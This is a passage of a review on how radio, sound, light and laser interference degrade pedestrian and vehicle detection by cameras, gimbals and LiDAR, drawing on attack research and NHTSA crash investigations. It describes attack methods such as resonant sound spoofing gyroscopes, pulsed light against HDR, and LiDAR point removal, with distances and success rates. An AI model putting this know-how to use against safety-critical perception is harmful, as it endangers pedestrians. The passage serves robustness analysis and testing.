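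Researchers still use simulated stripes. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a paper on attacks against trackers, software chooses the position and width of each stripe to disrupt tracking as much as possible. This can help find a tracker's weaknesses, but accidental interference would rarely produce such a well-placed pattern.

### Why detectors fail, and which designs cope best

A stripe runs across the full width of the image, so it affects every object at that height. If a pedestrian is close to the camera, the stripe's edge may cut across their body and break up their outline. A distant pedestrian may fit inside the stripe, which leaves their outline mostly intact but changes the colours of the person and the background together.

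Zhang and colleagues traced some of the errors in the street photographs to particular stages of the detectors. Faster R-CNN often failed to propose any region around a small object, so its later stage had nothing to examine. This happened especially with people and cars, which looked small from the bridge. YOLOv8 mistook large striped areas for trucks, and after the extra training it reported 34 false trucks. A map of the parts of the image that influenced one such result confirmed that the network was responding to the stripes.

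The simulation study provides some evidence that the general layout of a scene survives the interference. Networks that estimate the distance to each part of an image lost at most 1% of their score, while object detectors lost between 19% and 51%. This suggests that detectors depend more on the colours and textures that the stripes disturb. However, the two scores measure different things, and the distance score may not be sensitive to an error that covers only a pedestrian.

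No type of detector was the most robust in every experiment:

| Experiment | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| One real stripe, Jiang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
| Real stripes in a street, Zhang and colleagues | Co-DETR | YOLOv8 |
| Simulated stripes, Zhang and colleagues | YOLOv8 | Mask R-CNN and DETR |
| Rainbow bands, Zhang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |

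Co-DETR's strong performance in the street was credited to its transformer design. But DETR, an earlier transformer, and the older Mask R-CNN both lost about half their scores in the simulation study. The rainbow study compared very small versions of YOLO with a large version of Faster R-CNN, so its result may reflect network size more than design. Developers can't safely assume that a detector will withstand interference because a related one did.

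Training on damaged images helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues retrained three detectors on simulated stripes and reported that one, YOLOX, then kept up to 91% of its normal score, compared with 78% before. By a stricter measure, DETR improved from 45% to 63% and Faster R-CNN from 50% to 61%. After extra training on undamaged images, DETR and YOLOX both performed worse on striped images. The researchers used simulated stripes for both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the retraining would protect against real interference.

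### From the laboratory bench to a vehicle

The source of interference was very close to the camera in most of these experiments. It was about 2 centimetres from the cable in the street study and about 5 centimetres in the rainbow study. The greatest distance for any camera in *GlitchHiker* was about 8 centimetres with the standard equipment and just over 30 centimetres with a different antenna. Ren and colleagues ran their main tests at 7 centimetres and reached 1 metre in a separate demonstration.

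Radio energy weakens quickly with distance. In open space, a source 5 metres away delivers one ten-thousandth of the energy it would from 5 centimetres, and very close to a source the decline can be even steeper. These results are therefore weak evidence that a roadside transmitter could make a passing car miss someone. They are more relevant to sources inside the machine, because a motor or radio in a compact robot may be only centimetres from the camera cable. None of the six papers measured whether such parts emit enough energy to cause stripes.

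The cameras also differ from those in vehicles. Hobby kits often have an unshielded ribbon cable, while vehicle cameras commonly use a longer, shielded one. The shielding should reduce the energy that enters, but the extra length may increase it, so the net effect is hard to predict without a test. Ren and colleagues' CCD cameras were vulnerable even in their original metal cases, and extra shielding weakened the interference without eliminating it.

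All the detection rates come from individual images, with no tracker and no other sensors. A vehicle is more likely to lose a person for long enough to matter if the stripes stay in place. Jiang and colleagues found that stripes appeared sporadically and moved across the image unless the researchers synchronised the interference with the camera. Accidental interference would not normally be synchronised, so a person hidden by a stripe in one frame may be visible in the next. Deliberate interference could be synchronised to keep the stripes steadier.

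The experiments provide only limited support for the claim that equipment that complies with electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) standards remains vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues make this claim in their 2026 paper on using light-shielded pixels to detect interference, but they don't name a standard. Jiang and colleagues tested commercial products but give no EMC standard, certificate or test level for any of them. Ren and colleagues write that commercial CCD cameras go through thorough EMC tests, but they don't name a standard either.

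Most of these products probably met the EMC rules for consumer or industrial equipment, since manufacturers generally have to comply before they can sell them. However, the requirements for a home security camera differ from those for a car's safety equipment. The experiments show that ordinary cameras on the market can fail close to a strong source, but not whether a camera that has passed a vehicle manufacturer's immunity tests would fail in the same way.

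## Sound that disturbs camera stabilisers and motion sensors

Sound can blur a picture by moving the lens or the whole camera while the image sensor is still collecting light, whereas radio interference mostly damages the picture after the sensor has recorded it. Researchers have shown this blurring with phones, a webcam and drones, but not with a camera that a car or robot uses to avoid people.

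### How a stabiliser blurs a steady picture

If a camera moves during an exposure, the picture blurs. A stabiliser measures the movement and compensates for it. Optical stabilisers shift the lens or the image sensor, gimbals turn the whole camera with motors, and electronic stabilisers correct the picture in software.

A stabiliser usually measures movement with inertial sensors. An accelerometer measures changes in speed and a gyroscope measures rotation. Each contains a tiny mass on springs, and movement is calculated from how far the mass is displaced. The mass vibrates readily at a particular pitch, so sound at that pitch can set it vibrating while the device is still. The sensor reads the mass's position much less often than the mass vibrates, so the fast vibration appears in the readings as a slow movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The stabiliser then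 corrects for this false movement.

*Poltergeist*, which Ji, Cheng and colleagues published in 2021, models the resulting blur as an average over the exposure time *T*:

*B*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*i* + *u*(*t*), *j* + *v*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *X* is the sharp image, *B* is the blurred one, and *u* and *v* are the distances by which the picture has shifted at time *t*. If the picture slides 20 pixels sideways at a steady speed, a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide becomes a smear 30 pixels wide, and background makes up at least half of every pixel in it. A nearby pedestrian 100 pixels wide keeps a core 80 pixels wide with no background mixed in. The same disturbance should therefore hide distant people more easily.

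Sound usually makes the lens swing back and forth. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* explains that the lens spends most of its time near the two ends of the swing, where it changes direction, so the picture shows a double edge more than an even smear. The paper puts the limit of an optical stabiliser's travel at 1% to 3% of the image width. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, that is 19 to 58 pixels, which can be more than the width of a distant person.

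### Sound that shakes the camera itself

Sound can also blur a picture by shaking the camera or a loose part inside it. This movement is real, but it may be too fast for a stabiliser to follow, and it can also occur in a camera with no stabiliser. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) cites earlier work in which sound travelling through solid material moved camera parts and affected rolling-shutter images. Shielding the motion sensor from sound prevents false readings but does not stop a loose lens from moving, so the two mechanisms need different protection.

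In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used audible sound to shake a webcam that had no stabiliser. They fixed the webcam to a loudspeaker and pointed it at a monitor showing 100 everyday photographs. They filmed each photograph for three seconds at a time, with various steady tones and with no sound, and ran the detector YOLO11 on every frame. Two narrow ranges of low-pitched sound reduced the detection rate by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%. Most other tones had little effect. The researchers think the autofocus lens is the likely cause, because it is light and can slide along its axis.

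The researchers define the detection rate as the share of detections that score at least 0.5. If the detector draws no box around an object, the calculation excludes that object, so the rate may understate how many objects disappeared. The researchers also recorded the size and average colour of the detected objects to learn which features make an object vulnerable, but they report no results by size, colour or type, and therefore no miss rate for people. In two of the study's examples, the detector reported a person where there was only a road or a traffic light.

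Low-pitched sound bends around obstacles and may carry further than ultrasound, so the researchers expect it to work at longer range, but they did not test this. The webcam was in direct contact with the speaker throughout, so the experiment is better evidence about a camera mounted on a vibrating machine than about a camera across the room from the source of the sound.

Vibration can also damage a camera permanently. Apple's support page *Exposure to vibrations, like those generated by high-powered motorcycle engines* warns that strong engine vibration can degrade iPhone cameras, some of which have optical stabilisation. According to Android Authority (2021), the warning concerns long-term exposure. As with the deformed Land Rover cable, testing a new camera would not reveal such wear.

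### Simulated and physical results in *Poltergeist*

Ji and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation, using software to blur 200 photographs from each of two driving datasets. For each attempt, a program searched for a blur that would produce the desired error, within limits on how far sound could shift the motion sensors' readings. They tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the detector in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

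For the physical test, the researchers mounted a stabilised smartphone in a car, placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. They recorded twelve five-second videos and ran Faster R-CNN on them.

| Goal | Simulated, wide choice of outcomes | Simulated, one chosen outcome | Physical, one chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Not applicable | 100% | 98.3% |
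| Create an object | 87.9% | 17% to 46% | 43.7% |
| Change a label | 95.1% | 17% to 34% | 43.1% |

The paper's summary makes the attack look far weaker in physical tests than in simulation because it compares success rates for different goals. For creating objects and changing labels, the high simulated rates count any result from a broad group, such as any kind of road user or traffic sign, while the much lower physical rates count only a particular result, such as a truck. The simulated rates for a particular result were similar to the physical ones or lower.

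For hiding, the search found a blur that worked in 100% of cases, but not every blur would hide a person. This rate is a maximum, from a simulation that assumes the stabiliser follows the false readings perfectly.

In the simulations, the search created a false person in 12% of images for YOLOv3 on one dataset and in 89% for Faster R-CNN on the other. It could also make YOLOv4 mistake 90% of real people for cars, and Apollo's detector 75%, on the same dataset. A 2023 extended version of the study, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, reports that the blur also affected two networks that find lane markings.

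Only one of the physical videos involved hiding a person, and the detector missed that person in about 147 of 150 frames. The three remaining frames can split the misses into at most four unbroken runs, so at least one run lasted 37 frames, or 1.2 seconds. The car would have travelled roughly 7 to 10 metres in that time, which is enough to matter for braking. However, this result comes from one short video with sound tailored to the scene, and the paper gives no miss rate for the same drive without sound.

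### A blur and a sticker that are harmless apart

Blur can be much less effective when it isn't tailored to the scene. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) mounted phones on a small self-driving test vehicle and drove it towards a stop sign on closed roads. In the most successful stretch of 150 frames, blur from sound alone hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames. When they added a printed sticker designed to work with the blur, the detectors that the sticker targeted missed the sign in every frame of the most successful stretch. Without the sound, the sticker hid the sign in less than 1% of frames.

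Testing the camera with the sound alone and then with the sticker alone would have revealed almost no problems. Tests that apply one stress at a time can therefore miss failures that occur when stresses are combined. The stop sign result can't be applied directly to pedestrians, however, because the sticker was deliberately designed and, in the simulations, a person was the hardest type of object to hide.

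### A drone that follows the wrong person

Sound can also make a machine confuse two people it has detected correctly. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) studied drones that follow a chosen person or vehicle with a camera on a gimbal. Sound corrupts the readings of the gimbal's gyroscope, so the gimbal swings the camera to one side, with hardly any blur in the picture. Tracking relies on objects moving only a little between frames. After a sudden swing, a second person may appear where the first should be, and the drone then follows the second.

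| Test | Trials | Switched to the other target | Lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 108 for each tracker and gimbal | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Bench, sound source touching the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 20% |
| Bench, speaker about 10 cm away | 50 | 84% | 12% |
| In flight, sound source attached to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 20% |

The paper's headline figure for the physical tests, 95.5%, combines switches and losses over all 110 trials. Only ten of those trials took place in flight, with the drone hovering at about 5 metres and using its built-in tracker. Six of the ten succeeded, which is compatible with a true switching rate from about 26% to 88%. Li and colleagues also conclude that an attacker does not need physical access to the drone, but they base this on the bench test with a nearby speaker and did not affect a flying drone from a distance.

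Some trackers also failed without any sound. In the simulation, a simple tracker called SORT switched targets in 11% of calm trials and lost its target in 75% of trials in gusty wind. With sound, the two more advanced trackers, neural networks that compare appearance, switched in 83% to 97% of trials, more often than the two trackers that rely on movement, which switched in 56% to 69%. The researchers suggest that recognising appearance helped the networks lock on to the wrong person when they would otherwise have lost both people. Doubling the camera's frame rate reduced switches because the picture moved less between frames.

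Accidental noise would be unlikely to cause so many switches, because the method needs constant information about the gimbal and both targets, and adjusts the sound as they move. Success fell when the researchers replaced this planning with a constant push towards the second target. Accidental noise could more plausibly make a drone lose its target. In testing, it would be easy to overlook a robot switching from the worker it follows to another person, because both people would still be on its list of objects.

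### Which cameras and robots are exposed

Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, an article about the *Poltergeist* research, includes autonomous cars among the machines with optical stabilisers. But Ji and colleagues had not attacked the built-in cameras of a real autonomous vehicle, and they write in the *Poltergeist* paper that it is not clear which products are at risk. Many driver-assistance cameras have a fixed lens, a rigid mount behind the windscreen and no stabiliser. Each camera model has to be checked individually, including for electronic stabilisation, which has no moving parts but may still use a gyroscope.

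Drones commonly carry stabilised cameras, but their construction offers some protection from sound. Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, took apart a commercial drone and found its gyroscope deep in the body, under thick plastic and metal that airborne sound does not easily get through. When they used a laboratory laser to create sound in the air, it had no visible effect on the drone's video. Aiming the laser at the drone itself blurred the picture, because the vibration then travelled through solid material.

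The researchers also applied the worst blur from the drone's videos to other images. A small version of YOLOv8 lost 41% of its mean average precision, while two detectors about twenty times larger lost 11% to 19%. The researchers suggest that larger detectors are more resilient, but the difference may come partly from the images, because they tested YOLOv8 on pictures of car parks and drones and the larger detectors on everyday photographs.

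Distance limits deliberate interference too. Ji and colleagues could produce a chosen false reading in a phone's gyroscope from just over a metre away. Zhu and colleagues' attack worked from about 6 metres with a much larger sound source at the roadside, but only in combination with the printed sticker.

A robot may depend on inertial sensors even if its camera has no stabiliser. The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) describes how humanoid robots use these sensors for balance and movement, and warns that resonant sound can manipulate the sensors. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici review humanoid security in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025). They note that experiments have established such effects for certain types of sensor, and treat them as applying to any robot with the same type.

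If so, sound could make a robot misjudge the position of a person it has detected correctly, because many robots use estimates of their own movement to convert a position in the image into a position in the room. An error of 5 degrees in the robot's estimated heading would shift the estimated position of a person 10 metres away by about 0.9 metres. None of these studies measured such an error.

### A robot near loud machinery

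None of these studies tested a robot that detects people beside a working machine either, so what follows is inference. Loudness alone is probably not enough to mislead a motion sensor. Ji and colleagues played white noise, speech and tones of various pitches to a phone, and none produced false readings comparable to those from sound at the pitch where the sensor resonates. They tested only one phone, at volumes up to about 85 decibels, which some machinery exceeds. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary road vibration rarely blurred the picture in the way that activated their sticker.

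A machine that produces a strong, steady tone is more likely to cause trouble than one that is merely loud. Ultrasonic welders and cleaning baths are possible examples, and people nearby may not hear the frequencies that affect the sensor. The tone would have to match the sensor's resonant frequency and reach it through the robot's housing. Direct contact is a greater concern, because a camera bolted to the same frame as a motor or compressor receives vibration through the metal, as the webcam did from the speaker. The likely result is a moderate drop in the detector's confidence, which matters most for people who are already hard to detect.

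A site operator can check for this using the site's own machinery as the sound source. While the robot stands still, its motion sensors should register no movement when the machinery starts, unless the floor or frame is actually shaking. The operator can then compare how often the robot detects the same people with the machinery on and off, including people who are far away or poorly lit. The machinery should run through all its normal speeds, since a resonance may appear at only one of them. A general vibration test would not replace this check, because shaking the whole robot may not reproduce the effect of a high-pitched tone that disturbs only its gyroscope.

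## Light that misleads cameras

Shielding can keep radio energy out of a camera, and a rigid mount can protect it from sound, but a camera has to let light in. Light can therefore disturb every kind of camera, including fixed ones behind car windscreens. Much of the disruptive light comes from ordinary sources, such as emergency vehicles, the low sun and LED lamps.

### Flashing lights on emergency vehicles

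*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied whether flashing emergency lights make detectors miss the vehicle that carries them. The researchers called this effect EpileptiCar in an earlier version of the work. They put emergency lights on a parked car and filmed it through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems: one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3, one from an unnamed manufacturer, and five simpler devices sold online. They then ran four freely available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the footage.

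All four detectors found the car in the Tesla footage with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but their scores fluctuated when the lights were on, and three fell below 0.4 at times. In one frame SSD scored the car at 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame without the lights. In a recording from another camera, the confidence rose and fell at the same rate as the lamp flashed. The researchers attribute the drops to flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the picture.

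The effect depended on the lamp. Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with a set of blue lights, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue set. Darkness also made the scores less stable. In a series filmed at nightfall, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in the dark. Software with a detection threshold of 0.5 would still have detected the car throughout that test.

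Three trackers failed to make up for the lost detections. The researchers published the trackers' confidence over time but not the length of the gaps, so the result can't be converted into metres travelled.

Feldman and colleagues used the commercial systems only to record footage. They had no access to Tesla's own detector and did not test whether any system's warnings or brakes failed. They also measured detection of the car with the lights, not of a police officer or paramedic beside it. Someone standing there would be in the same flare and would probably have a lower detection score to begin with, but this is an inference. When the researchers reported their findings to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to scenes with flashing emergency lights. It did not say how many cases there were or what caused them.

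### Caracetamol, the proposed remedy

The same team proposed a software fix called Caracetamol. A neural network removes flare from each picture, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, runs on the cleaned picture. The original detector runs on the unaltered picture, and the software combines both sets of detections. The table gives results for the retrained copy on videos of real emergency vehicles.

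| Detector | Average confidence, original | Retrained only | Retrained, with flare removal | Detections above 0.5, original | Detections above 0.5, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

Almost all of Faster R-CNN's improvement came from retraining. Removing flare without retraining did not raise average confidence for any of the three detectors. YOLOv3 became steadier, but the share of its detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. A system with a very high confidence threshold could therefore detect less than before.

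Keeping the original detector protects against losing detections, but combining two detectors can add false detections, which the team did not measure. The flare removal increased YOLOv3's processing time by about a quarter. The team measured its benefit only for vehicles, so a developer seeking the same protection for people would have to retrain and test the detector on people near flashing lights.

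### What crash investigations established

The research began with 16 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency or roadworks scenes. The drivers had been using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control under the driver's supervision. In the crashes with available video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The collision warning came on just before impact in most of the crashes, so most of the cars had detected an obstacle, but too late. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes.

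Tesla updated Autopilot in autumn 2021 to detect emergency lights better in low light, and Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA asked why the company had not issued a recall. The update suggests that Tesla saw room for improvement at such scenes, but it doesn't show that the lights had stopped Autopilot from detecting the emergency vehicles, because recognising a flashing light is a different task from detecting a vehicle whose lights are flashing.

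NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies the defect as a system that did too little to keep drivers attentive. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes one crash in which a Tesla hit a child leaving a school bus, but doesn't mention the bus's warning lights. Neither document names flashing lights as a cause or describes a test that could rule them out.

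The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes one of the 16 crashes in detail. In Culver City, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle, which changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash and revealed a stationary fire truck with its emergency lights on. The Tesla accelerated, detected the truck 0.49 seconds before impact and hit it at about 50 km/h. Its automatic emergency braking did not activate.

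The crash happened at 8:40 in the morning, when Feldman and colleagues' results suggest the lights would have had little effect. Investigators had no camera data, so they could not check what the detector had received. NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and reliance on the system, and to a design that permitted both. It also noted that driver assistance has difficulty with stationary vehicles that suddenly come into view. In 2026 NTSB concluded that two night-time crashes, in which Fords hit ordinary stationary cars at highway speed, were probably beyond the abilities of the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. Flashing lights may therefore have contributed to the Tesla crashes, but driver assistance also has trouble with stationary vehicles that have no flashing lights. Feldman and colleagues say on their project page that they do not know whether the effect they found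 caused the crashes.

### Sun glare

Glare appears more clearly in crash records. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes.

Tesla's FSD includes a function meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, this function either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the function might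 have affected three of the nine crashes.

The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article on the news site Electrek. One request concerned an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us".

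These crashes are the closest cases in the US record to ordinary light making a vehicle fail to detect a person. However, NHTSA did not state in its 2026 summaries whether FSD detected the pedestrian who died, and it grouped glare with fog and dust, which obscure the scene differently.

### Saturation and cameras that merge exposures

Glare hides objects mainly by saturating the camera's photodiodes. A person standing against a low sun can disappear into a white patch, and lens flare reduces the contrast around that patch.

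Many cameras counter glare with high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. They take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, using the short ones for bright areas and the long ones for dark areas. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a laser beside a real stop sign shone into the lens of a camera 10 metres away. The detector missed the sign without HDR but found it with HDR, with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. It mistook a building for a train both with and without HDR. The test covered only one scene.

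High dynamic range (HDR) imaging merges several exposures and assumes that the light stays much the same from one to the next. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with pulsed light. The pulses fall unevenly on the exposures, so the camera merges pictures that don't match. The researchers tested seven cameras indoors and compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured brightness and with irregular flashing.

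The cameras reacted very differently. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light. On a Wyze security camera, 34% of frames were that dark. The Wyze also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, as it would in the dark, but did not do this in any of the 20 trials with the other two kinds of light. Some other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures.

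The darkening figures compare pulsed light with steady light, which itself brightened the picture. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 units with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 with pulses, so the typical pulsed frame was only about a fifth darker than with no added light. On a camera without HDR, 27% of pulsed frames were still at least 50% darker than under steady light, so HDR's merging of exposures does not explain the whole effect.

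Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The targets included a pedestrian, but the paper's summary gives figures only for a traffic cone. The pulses severely darkened the area around the cone in 23% of frames and reduced its contrast with the background by up to 91%. The screen showed neither the planned path nor the blocked path that had appeared without the pulses. The researchers did not observe OpenPilot's internal detections, so the test gives no miss rate.

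In simulations, the effect was strong only at night and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. By day, the change in the picture stayed below about 8%. A simulated defence that discards an exposure inconsistent with the others reduced the median brightness error at night from 60% to 13%.

### Flicker and the rolling shutter

Many LED lamps flicker too quickly for people to notice. Domeke and colleagues cite earlier research in which this flicker disturbed HDR pictures because a lamp was on during one exposure and off during another. This flicker is an everyday version of their attack, although it usually affects the lamp and its surroundings more than the whole picture.

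Sun glare can hide a pedestrian for many seconds, while LED flicker changes from frame to frame and leaves gaps that a tracker can bridge more easily. A longer exposure makes a camera more likely to catch an LED while it is on, but Feldman and colleagues found that longer exposures made detection less stable near emergency lights, so a setting that helps with one kind of light can worsen detection under another. Both glare and flicker are foreseeable in normal use, which matters for safety rules.

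A flickering lamp can also produce stripes in a camera with a rolling shutter, because rows exposed while the lamp is on come out brighter than the others. These stripes don't involve lost rows, unlike the purple ones from radio interference.

The strength of the stripes depends on the exposure time. If a lamp is on for half of each flicker cycle, an exposure shorter than half a cycle gives some rows the lamp's full light and others none. With an exposure of ten cycles, the lamplight reaching any two rows differs by at most about a tenth. Cameras use short exposures in bright surroundings, but outdoors the sun outshines most lamps. Visible stripes are therefore more likely in images from a robot in a brightly lit warehouse than in those from a car in daylight.

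Researchers have known for years that flickering light can be used deliberately to mislead cameras. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used a lamp whose flicker people can't see to make a neural network mislabel objects, and noted that lamps on mains electricity also create flicker patterns. In *They See Me Rollin'*, a flickering light source hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors had found without it. That figure comes from selected settings and covers all objects, not only people. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the interference. GhostStripe (2024) applied the rolling-shutter effect to traffic signs.

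### Infrared light

Image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that this light appears in the picture as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. The detector therefore receives an object in the wrong colours, while a person at the scene would notice nothing. The researchers used an infrared display to mislead networks that classify traffic signs.

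An infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor would remove the false colours. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) argues against this because infrared helps cameras detect lane markings and because filters for every camera in a large fleet would be expensive. Cost is a weaker objection than the loss of useful light, since consumer cameras commonly contain such a filter. The loss would matter most for security cameras and robots that use infrared lamps to see people in the dark.

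The same team published 100 photographs of traffic signs, half of them with added infrared light. They knew of no other public dataset with infrared sources. Because the photographs are of signs, developers can't use them to measure how often a system fails to recognise people.

### From traffic signs to people

Most research on deliberately misleading cameras with light uses traffic signs and traffic lights. The same camera effects occur with people, because a saturated area or a bright stripe forms in the same way whatever object is behind it. However, the success rates do not apply to people, because the recognition tasks differ. A sign classifier is often given an image of only the sign and has to choose between similar labels, such as two speed limits that differ by one digit, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find a person in a whole scene and can use their outline as well as their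 colours.

Road signs also reflect light strongly back towards its source, while most clothing, apart from reflective workwear, does not. Some attacks also depend on precise control. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes earlier rolling-shutter work in which a laser made software misread the colour of traffic lights, more successfully from green to red than the reverse. The attacker had to synchronise the laser with the camera and track the moving car, which no accidental light source would do.

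Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, found that a detector's confidence score for a pedestrian depended on the level of ordinary light and on the pedestrian's distance, angle and height relative to the camera. A pedestrian could lower their average score by up to 0.13 by choosing a route through places where the detector was less confident. This is much smaller than the swings of more than 0.5 that emergency lights caused for a car, and it involved no interfering light. It could still matter when combined with flare if the pedestrian already scores close to the detection threshold.

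## Light and radio interference with LiDAR

A LiDAR emits its own light, so it can detect a pedestrian on a dark street where a camera performs poorly. But its receiver also detects light from other sources, and radio waves can interfere with its electronics. The LiDAR experiments come closest to showing whether a vehicle would miss a person, because two of them measured how often a detector missed a real pedestrian as a car approached at normal driving speed.

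### How false returns add or remove points

A LiDAR is usually set to keep only the strongest return from each direction. If light from another source is stronger than the true echo, the sensor reports a point at the wrong distance and drops the real one. The false point still lies along the line of the sensor's pulse.

The effect on pedestrian detection depends on where the false points land. Points that form the outline of a car can make the detector report a car that isn't there. Points at random distances break up the pedestrian's shape. The sensor or the driving software deletes points that are closer than a set minimum distance. If the false points fall within that distance, they are deleted too, but they have already replaced the true echoes, so nothing remains in that direction and the road looks clear.

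Points can be missing from a LiDAR scan without interference, even when the sensor is working normally. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a mirror sheet on the road, which reflected the laser pulses away from the LiDAR. The gap resembled the shadow that a car leaves in a point cloud, so detectors reported a car there, but the mirror didn't hide any people.

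### How many points a detector needs

Many of the early experiments used the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 lasers. It measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 2 degrees vertically. At that spacing, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 70 points at 10 metres, 17 at 20 metres and 4 at 40 metres.

A detector can fail to detect a pedestrian even when some of these points remain. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) deleted a progressively wider slice of the point cloud around each of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Removing every point took a slice 8 degrees wide for pedestrians and 24 degrees for vehicles. The table shows the slice width at which each system stopped detecting them.

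| System | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |

For PointPillars and Apollo, the researchers counted an object as lost when the average confidence fell below the detection threshold. For Autoware, an open-source driving system that groups neighbouring points into objects, they counted an object as lost only when its group was empty. This criterion is stricter, so the Autoware figures are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers chose objects that Apollo's detector had found with high confidence, so people who are harder to detect would probably be lost sooner.

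Training affects how many LiDAR points a detector needs to recognise a car. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of the PointPillars detector trained on five datasets. Two versions could still detect a car when only 10 of its points were left, and cars were harder to hide from them using interference. But in simulations with badly scattered points, those two detected false cars in 90% and 100% of cases on average, compared with 10% to 30% for the other three. Making a detector more sensitive to sparse points may therefore cause more needless braking.

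### Removing a pedestrian from an older sensor

Early experiments mostly added false points to the LiDAR data. Sun, Cao and colleagues could reliably produce at most 200 on a VLP-16 sensor in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), whereas a real car just ahead returns about 2,000. Their attack therefore relied on weaknesses in the object detector as well as in the sensor.

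Cao and colleagues later removed thousands of points from the same type of sensor. In one test, a pedestrian crossed in front of a stationary car, 4 metres from its roof-mounted LiDAR. Autoware stopped detecting the pedestrian, whose points all vanished in the affected area. The effect weakened as the researchers moved the light source further from the LiDAR, up to 10 metres, and was weaker by day than at night.

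The study's best-known result is a 92.7% success rate with a car moving at about 5 km/h, where success meant that at least 90% of the points on the target, a traffic cone, disappeared. The researchers tested a person only with a LiDAR on a small robot moving at 0.1 metres per second, where the equivalent rate was 95.9%. Both rates measure the loss of LiDAR points and don't show how often a detection system would miss the target.

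Cao and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator to study the consequences for driving. The simulated car accelerated towards a pedestrian or a stationary car at a crossing, reaching at most 32 km/h. Normally it slowed down and stopped more than 10 metres short. When the obstacle's points disappeared, it accelerated instead, and it could hit the obstacle even if the points were missing for only 40% of the journey. Once the points returned, the car could avoid a collision only if it still had room to brake. The simulation assumed that the interference removed every point in the affected area, which the physical tests did not always achieve.

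### Why a working camera did not save the detection

Cao and colleagues also tested three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. They left the camera images untouched and deleted slices of the point cloud as before. The table gives the share of the 100 pedestrians that each system detected.

| Width of the missing slice | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
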